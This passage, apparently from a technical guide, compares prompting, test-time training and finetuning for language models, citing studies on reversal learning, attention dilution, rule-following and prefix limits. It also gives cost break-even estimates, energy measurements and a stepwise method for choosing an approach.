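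The largest test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The articles described real-world relations but used invented nouns, verbs and adjectives. Putting articles in the prompt again worked better than training on them for reversals and syllogisms, even though the prompt held only about an eighth of the articles. Lampinen and colleagues left out the rest because the articles repeated some facts and longer prompts confused the model. Neither approach did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

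The finetuned model could reverse some of the facts in these articles. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may more easily infer that an eagle is a bird if it has also learned that eagles have wings. Isolated facts, like those about the celebrities, have no related facts to help in this way.

Finetuning did better than prompting in some tests with a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, including the syllogisms based on the articles. Small models tend to be worse at learning from a prompt. The study covered only these two models, both now old and neither trained to reason at length, so the prompt's advantage may be larger or smaller today.

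### Adding the model's own inferences

The finetuned model failed on facts that it could reverse when they were in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues therefore had a model write out such inferences and added them to the finetuning data. They did this in two ways:

1. In the local version, the model rewrites one sentence at a time. From "trillips are taller than zax", it produces "zax are shorter than trillips" and similar statements.
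2. In the global version, the prompt contains the whole dataset, and the model writes down what follows from one document in combination with the others.

Finetuning on the expanded data was about as accurate as putting the material in the prompt on the celebrity reversals, and more accurate in many of the tests on the articles. It also helped with rephrased versions of facts already in the training data. The expanded data stated things that previously had to be inferred, but added no outside information.

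The local prompt included a reversal among its examples, so the researchers had partly built the inference they were testing into the remedy. A user who doesn't know what questions will come up would have to rely on more general instructions. The global prompt used such instructions and generally did best on the articles, which is encouraging.

The model also learned more from the expanded data when the program made each sentence a separate training example. If a document states the same fact three times in different words, the second and third versions are easy to predict from the first, so training on them together teaches the model little. Without the added inferences, splitting the articles sometimes made the results worse.

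The remedy is less well established for procedures than for facts. Lampinen and colleagues invented a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions, in which, for example, bˣ becomes xᵇ and "sin" becomes "meep". With few worked examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was finetuned on them. Adding more examples to the prompt hardly changed its performance, whereas finetuning on more examples steadily improved it. With eight examples, finetuning worked better if each answer began with a note, written by a program from the known rules, naming the kinds of function involved. Notes written by a language model did not help.

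### Why long documents cause problems

A prompt can hold a whole book, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will use the right sentence. The reason has to do with attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token i, the network computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each earlier token j, a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The match between query and key determines a weight:

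weight on j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / sum of exp(qᵢ · k / √d) over all available tokens

Here d is the length of the vectors. The output for token i is the average of the value vectors, using these weights.

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called score dilution. Suppose the relevant token's score, the number inside the exponential, is 5 higher than every other token's. The relevant token gets 60% of the weight when there are 100 other tokens, but only 1.5% when there are 10,000. To keep 60%, it would need a lead of 9.6. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

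They tested this on two tasks in which the relevant material stayed the same and only the surrounding text grew. In one, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights had to find a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code. In the other, the models had to find an incorrect entry in a log of up to 500 bank transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the text grew. Letting the model reason before answering helped with short texts, but the benefit almost disappeared with long ones.

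Bansal and colleagues argue that extra reasoning can't solve the problem because the model computes attention for each new token with the same weights. A token that gives the relevant passage 1% of its attention can pass on little of what the passage contains. Their proof covers a single attention layer and makes an exception for cases where the model finds the passage while generating at least one reasoning token. The model can then copy the passage out, and later tokens can attend to the copy, so reasoning can still help with long texts.

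### Training on the document itself

Test-time training is another way to use the document. The methods here train the model on material in the prompt, whereas test-time reinforcement learning rewards answers that agree with a vote. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues applied the idea to ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which a few solved examples illustrate a hidden rule. They turned each puzzle's examples into small training tasks and updated the model on them before it answered. Those examples included labels, but a long document can supply a training signal without labels because the model can be trained to predict each token from the ones before it.

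Bansal and colleagues use this signal to improve the model's queries:

1. The model reads the whole document once, and the program stores the keys and values of every token.
2. The program picks a short random passage from the document.
3. It computes how well the model predicts each token of the passage, using the stored keys and values for the preceding text.
4. It adjusts only the weights that produce the queries, so that the model predicts the passage better.
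5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a few times, it has the adapted model answer the user's question.

The loss in step 3 is the ordinary one from pretraining, −Σ log p(next token | text so far). Updating only the queries saves computation, because changing all the weights would also change the keys and values, and the model would have to reread the document at every step. Bansal and colleagues estimate that one such step on 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens.

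The method raised Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on parts of ZeroScrolls, two collections of long-document tasks. It also scored higher than having the model reason with the same amount of computation. These gains are large, but they come from small models, and a model that is already better at finding passages in long texts would gain less. The loss also measures how well the model predicts the document rather than how well it answers the question, so the method helps only if better prediction leads to better answers.

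Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, write information about the prompt into a different part of the network. Between attention layers, a transformer has blocks that process each token separately, each ending in a multiplication by a matrix W. In selected blocks, let zₜ be the list of numbers that W multiplies at token t, and hₜ the block's input at that token. The program looks for a change D to the matrix that minimises

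Σ ‖P hₜ₊₁ − (W + D) zₜ‖² + λ‖D‖²

The first term is small when the block's output at each token is close to its input at the next token, transformed by the matrix P. The second term keeps the change small. The problem has an exact solution, so no repeated training steps are needed. The program fits D to at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, adds a multiple of D to W, has the model answer, and then restores the original W.

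The table shows the gains over the released models on RULER, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. RULER is a set of synthetic tests of how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

| Model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 |

On LongBench-v2, the method gained 5.6 points with Llama and 3.7 with Mistral. However, users can't apply it directly to a released model. Ouyang and colleagues first had to continue pretraining each model so that it learned P and could use the changed matrices. The extra pretraining alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, since an earlier method with the same data and computation but a different target for the updates brought no improvement on RULER.

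### Learning to apply a set of rules

A procedure may fit easily in a prompt and still be hard to follow. *PRISM* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that read both images and text. Each of its 1,000 test items contains an image and about ten rules, which might concern a poster's layout or wording. Each rule is marked critical, important or optional. The model has to decide whether the image passes each rule and whether it passes overall.

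If any critical rule fails, the image fails. Otherwise, the remaining rules determine a score:

s = (3 × important rules passed + optional rules passed) / (3 × important rules + optional rules)

The image fails if s is below 0.5. The prompt for judging all the rules at once did not include this formula, so the model had to learn it from training examples or approximate it from the priority labels. Under strict accuracy, an item is correct only if the model judges every rule correctly and gets the overall verdict right.

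The training data consisted of 10,000 synthetic items. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote their rules, and a stronger commercial model, Seed2.0 Lite, supplied verdicts with explanations. Because these verdicts are labels from outside the model, the comparison is between label-free prompting and distillation. The researchers mixed the items with about 100,000 general examples of questions about images. The baseline models trained only on the general examples.

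The best method without further training was to ask the model about one rule at a time and have a program apply the formula. It beat a prompt with two worked examples. The table shows strict accuracy as a percentage.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, all rules at once | 20.6 | 25.1 |
| Baseline, all rules at once | 9.5 | 16.6 |
| Baseline, one rule at a time | 21.0 | 24.1 |
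| After training on the rule data | 30.1 | 33.2 |

Asking about one rule at a time recovered 56% of training's gain over the baseline for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. But the general finetuning had made both baselines much worse at this task than the released models. The smaller baseline scored below the 13.7% a program would get by answering "pass" to everything. Asking about one rule at a time only brought the baselines back to roughly the level of the released models. He and colleagues did not try it on the released models, where it might have scored higher. The trained models still scored 8 to 10 points higher than the released models when both judged all the rules at once.

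The improvement depended on the specific data used. With 10,000 added examples from any of five other collections, the smaller model scored at most 15.0%. Removing the priority labels from the rule data lowered its score from 30.1% to 23.6%. The trained model had also learned much of the formula. When it judged every rule correctly, its overall verdict was right 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the baseline.

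But some of the gain depended on the output format. When the researchers asked for a plain list instead of the structured format used in training, the smaller trained model's score fell to 17.2% and the larger one's to 23.7%. The larger model's lead over its baseline shrank from 16.6 points to 3.0. Rewording the rules did not cause a similar drop. Someone who trains a model on a procedure should therefore keep the output format fixed or vary it in the training data.

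### Can a prompt replace finetuning in principle?

These experiments compare particular prompts with particular training runs, so a better prompt might always exist. Sharma's theorem suggests that one does if the prompt can contain the finetuning data and if context and computing power are unlimited. For typical tasks, the stated error in matching the finetuned model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt.

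The assumptions give this result little practical use. A user with the finetuning data has labels and could simply finetune. One version of the theorem requires the examples in the prompt to be samples from the finetuned model's output, so the user would need to have finetuned the model already.

The prompt would also be too long to use. In Sharma's example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the prompted model has to match the finetuned model's next-token probabilities after 100 different texts. To match them within an error of 0.1, with a 99% chance of success, the prompt needs about 4.6 billion samples. Sharma notes that this is a worst case and that choosing relevant examples could reduce the number, but reports no experiments.

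The bounds also contain an error term, η, for how imperfectly the model learns from examples in its prompt. Sharma assumes that η is small. A user would need to know whether it is small for their model and task, and Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that this varies.

### What a prompt cannot change

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) looked for the limits of prompting by studying prefixes. A prefix consists of vectors that a developer trains and inserts before the input at every attention layer, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the vectors can take any values, a prefix can do everything a text prompt in the same position can do, and more.

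Suppose that a token gives three earlier tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If a prefix takes half of the total, the weights become 30%, 15% and 5%. Their proportions stay the same, because the prefix adds a term to the denominator of the attention formula but leaves the three numerators alone. For a prefix of one vector with attention weight a, the layer's output becomes

new output = a × (prefix's value vector) + (1 − a) × (old output)

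Within one layer, the prefix can therefore push the output in a fixed direction but can't make the model attend to different parts of the input, whereas finetuning can do both.

Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Full finetuning reached 85% accuracy, and a prefix of one vector reached 0%. When a similar model had learned four tasks in pretraining, including both sorting orders, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy.

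A deeper model trained on the same four tasks could also combine them. With a prefix of ten vectors, it sorted digits and added one to each with 93% accuracy, though it had never done both together. But its accuracy was only 1% when replacing each digit with the number of times that digit appeared, which required a different skill.

The exact limit applies to a single attention layer. In a deeper network, a prefix changes the first layer's output and so affects attention in the next layer. Petrov and colleagues give evidence that prefixes are still weaker than finetuning in such networks, but do not prove it in general. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns in large language models considerably and still performed badly. Fixed attention may therefore not be the main reason prefixes fail in practice.

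Some later theorems seem to contradict the idea of a limit. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, a 2024 paper by the same team, proved that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. That result requires particular weights, which ordinary pretraining may not produce. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) removed this requirement by showing that even a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate a broad class of continuous functions if it receives the right vectors before its input.

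Hsu and Lai's construction shows why this is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' experiments. To approximate a function f, they take n points x₁ to xₙ at which they know its values y₁ to yₙ, and choose the vectors so that the network computes approximately

f(x) ≈ Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

This is a weighted average of the known values, in which nearby points count most and h controls how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The vectors act as a table of answers, and the network only looks up and averages the entries. Building the table requires labels, which are the known values of the function, and access to the model's weights. The table can also be enormous, since halving the error bound for a typical continuous function of ten variables takes roughly 64 times as many vectors. Language is made of discrete tokens, and according to *On the Universality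 of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), researchers had not yet explored how well prompting can approximate discrete functions.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains the limit of prompting by what the model learned in pretraining. An ideal model that has learned to predict data from many tasks treats the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. A long enough prompt can identify the target if it is one of those tasks, but there may be no prompt that works if the target is a mixture of tasks or requires substantially new behaviour.

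They tested this on small networks pretrained to predict flips of coins with random biases. When the target was a single coin that came up heads 20% of the time, a prefix of six trained vectors was enough for optimal predictions. They then used a mixture in which each sequence came from a coin with either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. A prompt with mostly tails suggests the first coin and one with mostly heads the second, while an even mix suggests a fair coin, which is not in the mixture. Even a trained prefix could not produce optimal predictions for this mixture, but finetuning the weights could.

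Nobody can list the tasks that a large language model's pretraining covered, so it is hard to say in advance which tasks a prompt can get the model to do. A prefix could not get Petrov and colleagues' tiny model to sort numbers in descending order, but any current chatbot can do it when asked, because its training text contains many lists in both orders.

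## Comparing costs and choosing a method

Finetuning costs money once, before the first query, while voting and power sampling cost extra on every query. The cheaper option depends mainly on how many queries a user will run before the model needs replacing.

### The break-even point

Let F be the one-off cost of finetuning, c the cost of a query to the finetuned model, and d the cost of the same query with an inference-time method. Finetuning pays for itself after n queries:

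n = F / (d − c)

Suppose that finetuning costs $500 and each query to the finetuned model costs $0.001. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500, so at the same price per token, a power-sampled query would cost $0.00884. Finetuning would then save $0.00784 per query and recover its training cost after about 64,000 queries, or about 175 a day for a year.

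If d is no larger than c, no number of queries will recover the cost of training, and only better answers can justify it. A user can also assign a dollar value to better answers. If each error costs five cents to correct and the finetuned model makes four fewer errors per 100 queries, the saving grows by $0.002 per query and the break-even point falls to about 51,000 queries.

Answer length matters even more. With a fixed block size, power sampling's token multiplier grows in proportion to length, and a longer answer also costs more before the multiplier is applied. The table still uses a training cost of $500 and a price of $1.47 per million tokens, so a 679-token answer costs $0.001.

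| Tokens per answer | Power sampling's multiplier | Break-even against power sampling | Break-even against a vote over eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 4.4 | 290,000 | 140,000 |
| 679 | 8.84 | 64,000 | 71,000 |
| 1,358 | 17.7 | 15,000 | 36,000 |
| 3,072 | 40 | 2,800 | 16,000 |

Doubling the answer length cuts the break-even point against power sampling to less than a quarter of its value, but only halves it against a vote, because a vote costs eight times as much as one answer at any length. The table's multipliers are too low for short answers. With the full count of about 13, the break-even point for a 679-token answer falls to about 42,000. For a 340-token answer, the full count is almost 8, so power sampling costs about as much as the vote.

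Finetuning can also save money by shortening the prompt, a benefit that OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists. This saving is small when input is cheap. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the low-cost model GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, or $0.01 if the text is already cached. Without caching, a 3,000-token codebook adds $0.0003 to each query. If a finetuned model had the same prices and didn't need the codebook, it would have to answer about 1.7 million queries to recover $500. With caching, it would take about 17 million, leaving aside the charge for writing to the cache.

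Falling prices raise the break-even point. OpenAI cut the price of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% on 30 July 2026. If both kinds of query in the first example became 80% cheaper after the user had paid for training, the break-even point would rise from 64,000 to about 320,000. Discounts for slow processing also raise it. OpenAI takes 40% off the token price of some models for customers who can wait up to eight hours. Applied to both kinds of query, that discount would raise the break-even point to about 106,000.

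### Costs outside the formula

Both approaches need a labelled test set, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison, but finetuning on correct answers also needs training labels. If each label costs a dollar, 500 training labels would double the one-off cost in the first example and raise the break-even point to about 128,000 queries. Some tasks need far more labels. The classifiers that Iqbal and colleagues trained needed from 100 to several thousand to outperform a zero-shot model.

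Two methods that use the same number of tokens can differ greatly in speed. A program can generate all the answers for a vote at once, so with enough processors the vote takes about as long as generating the longest answer. Power sampling has to make its rewrites one after another, because each starts from the text left by the previous one. Splitting a task into separate questions, as in the *PRISM* experiments, which used ten calls per item, need not be slow either. OpenAI's Decisions API, a service for short answers in a fixed format, accepts up to 400 questions per request and runs ten times as fast as the company's standard interface.

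Running the finetuned model also costs money. According to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers can run finetuned Nova models on demand or reserve capacity for them. A user who instead rents a processor pays for it even when it is idle. At an assumed $2 an hour, the rent is $1,460 a month, which is less than the cost of power sampling, at $0.00884 per query, only if the user runs more than about 165,000 queries a month. Recovering the training cost would take additional queries.

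When a provider retires a base model, the user has to pay to finetune a successor, if a suitable one exists. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer described running a finetuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live service. Google planned to shut the model down on 17 June 2026, and at the time of the post customers could not yet finetune any Gemini 3 model. A finetuned model that lasts only six months has to answer about 350 queries a day to reach the break-even point of 64,000 queries.

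Training for one purpose can also damage other abilities, as it did with the baselines in the *PRISM* experiments and with Karan and Du's Phi-3.5 model, which became worse at programming after training on mathematics. Removing a low-rank adapter restores the original model exactly, but the damage remains whenever the adapter is in use. The test set should therefore include some of the other tasks the model has to do.

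### Energy use in text classification

*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) measured the electricity that different classifiers use. The main task was to assign one of 14 topics to each public comment about where Germany should store its nuclear waste. The language models did this zero-shot from a list of topic names. The main alternative was a small encoder that turned each comment into 768 numbers, followed by a linear classifier trained on 189 labelled comments to predict the topic from those numbers. This takes much less computation than finetuning because the encoder's weights stay fixed.

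The researchers repeated the test on four public datasets with 200 training examples each. The table compares the linear classifier with the language model that scored highest on each task. Energy is the total in watt-hours (Wh) for each test set, which had 189 or 200 texts.

| Task | Linear classifier: accuracy | Energy | Best language model: accuracy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste comments, 14 topics | 57% | 0.12 | 51% (Qwen2.5 72B) | 48.7 |
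| News, 4 topics | 83% | under 0.01 | 88% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 34.2 |
| Yelp reviews, 1 to 5 stars | 43% | 0.04 | 68% (Qwen2.5 72B) | 38.2 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 79% | 0.01 | 91% (Jamba Mini 1.5) | 8.4 |
| Emotions, 6 classes | 59% | under 0.01 | 61% (DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B) | 670.4 |

On the nuclear waste comments, the linear classifier was more accurate than every language model and used about a four-hundredth of the energy of the best one. The language models did better on the other four tasks, and by a wide margin on the Yelp reviews. Picking the best of eleven language models after seeing the scores overstates their performance a little, and the public datasets may have been in their pretraining data. But some of the language models' scores are probably too low. Qwen2.5 7B got 1% on the news task, where guessing would give about 25%, so most of its answers probably failed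 to match the expected format.

Reasoning used much more energy for little or no benefit. On the nuclear waste comments, a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason used 702 Wh and scored 46%, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B used 48.6 Wh and scored 48%. On the emotions task, the reasoning model beat Phi 3.5 MoE by one percentage point but used 76 times as much energy.

These figures leave out the energy for training and for loading the models. The linear classifier finished in under two seconds, too short for the measuring software to be precise, but the gap is far too large for this to change the result. A user can also estimate energy from running time. On a cluster with Nvidia H100 processors, Zschache and Hartwig found that

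energy in Wh ≈ (0.1 + 0.09 × number of processors) × running time in seconds

Other hardware needs its own constants. Adding processors shortened the runs but did not save energy, and newer hardware was not always more efficient. For answers of a few tokens, Llama 3.1 8B used about half as much energy on older A30 processors as on the H100, but the reasoning version used less than half as much on the H100 as on the A30s.

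Electricity costs alone would rarely determine which method to choose. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, classifying a million such comments would cost about $39 with Qwen2.5 72B and 10 cents with the linear classifier. The linear classifier would have to process about 13 million comments to recover $500 through electricity savings. Running time is a more practical concern, since Qwen took 164 seconds to classify the 189 comments and the linear classifier took 1.6 seconds.

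### Which models users can finetune

Users can prompt many of the strongest models but cannot finetune them, and OpenAI is withdrawing finetuning from the older models that still allow it. According to its schedule, OpenAI closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never finetuned a model. On 2 July it stopped new jobs for organisations that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

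A finetuned OpenAI model runs only until OpenAI retires its base model. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, that will happen on 14 January 2027, so a model finetuned just before the finetuning deadline will last little more than a week. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the removal date for finetuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI lists no other models as available for finetuning.

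Users may get less warning of a model's retirement than they expect. OpenAI's stated policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but its schedule lists 14 October as the notice date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, three months before the shutdown. Microsoft also hosts GPT-4o and plans to keep deployments running until 31 March 2027.

A prompt-only service can also restrict inference-time methods. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return log-probabilities. That rules out power sampling and the corrections for biased label words, but users can still take a vote across repeated answers if they vary at the default settings.

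Google still offers finetuning, though not for all its models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced on 20 November 2026 that supervised finetuning was generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same month's announcements of the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon list no finetuning. In September, Google Cloud added a preview of reinforcement learning to its web console. Customers can supply the reward as Python code or have another model grade the answers, which removes the need for an answer key.

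Amazon's services include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. SageMaker, a separate Amazon service, added 12 more models in March 2026, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5 72B, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). SageMaker supports supervised finetuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for these models.

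Some developers now build models specifically for others to finetune. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling in July 2026 and made the model available on Tinker, its finetuning service. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company presents Inkling as a good base for customisation rather than as the strongest model. Users who have downloaded a model's weights can also keep using them after the developer moves to a newer model, so they are not forced to retrain.

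Many users have to choose between a very strong model they can only prompt and a weaker one they can train. After finetuning, the weaker model has to beat the stronger model's prompted score as well as its own score before training.

### The order in which to try the methods

Trying the cheapest methods first makes sense because each result becomes the baseline for the next method. OpenAI recommends a similar order but puts the tests before the prompt.

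1. Write a baseline prompt that describes the task and every label, and run it on about 50 unlabelled inputs in two or three wordings. Go on when the answers are complete and a program can read them. Stop and repair the prompt if many answers break off, ignore the format or give nearly every input the same label.

2. Label about 200 randomly chosen inputs, and set aside a second labelled set for the final score. If the whole 95% interval lies above the accuracy the task requires, stop and use the prompt. Otherwise, read the errors before going on. Where the model lacks a definition or a fact, put the codebook or document in the prompt and test again, because sampling more answers will not supply it. If two people who know the task disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the model, stop and clarify the task first.

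3. Draw eight to 16 answers for each test input and take a vote. Stop here if the vote is accurate enough and the expected number of queries is below the break-even point. Go on if the vote is accurate but too expensive, or if the correct answer often appears among the samples and loses. If it rarely appears at all, the model's own answers are a poor source of examples or training data, and a stronger model or human labels are a better investment. This last check means little when there are only a few possible answers. For essays and programs, replace the vote with a choice by probability or a test suite.

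4. Have the model label a new batch of inputs, remove contradictory labels, and put some of the rest in the prompt as examples. As a control, run the same examples with random labels. Go on if the model's labels clearly beat the random ones on the test set but accuracy is still too low, or if the longer prompt costs too much. If the two do equally well, the examples are only showing the format, so keep a few and stop generating more. Also stop if the labels follow something irrelevant, such as the length of a text or an opinion mentioned in it.

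5. Update the weights, beginning with a small run on a low-rank adapter. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, adding more if they help, and rethinking the task or prompt if they have no effect. The examples can be the model's own labels from step 4, but if accuracy stops rising as their number grows, the next improvement will probably need correct labels. Another option is to train on a stronger model's answers, though Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* warns that this gains less when the smaller model already performs nearly as well. Go on to a full run if the small one improves the test score and the expected queries before the base model's retirement exceed the break-even point. Stop if accuracy falls while the model's answers agree more and more, or if it loses other abilities the user needs.
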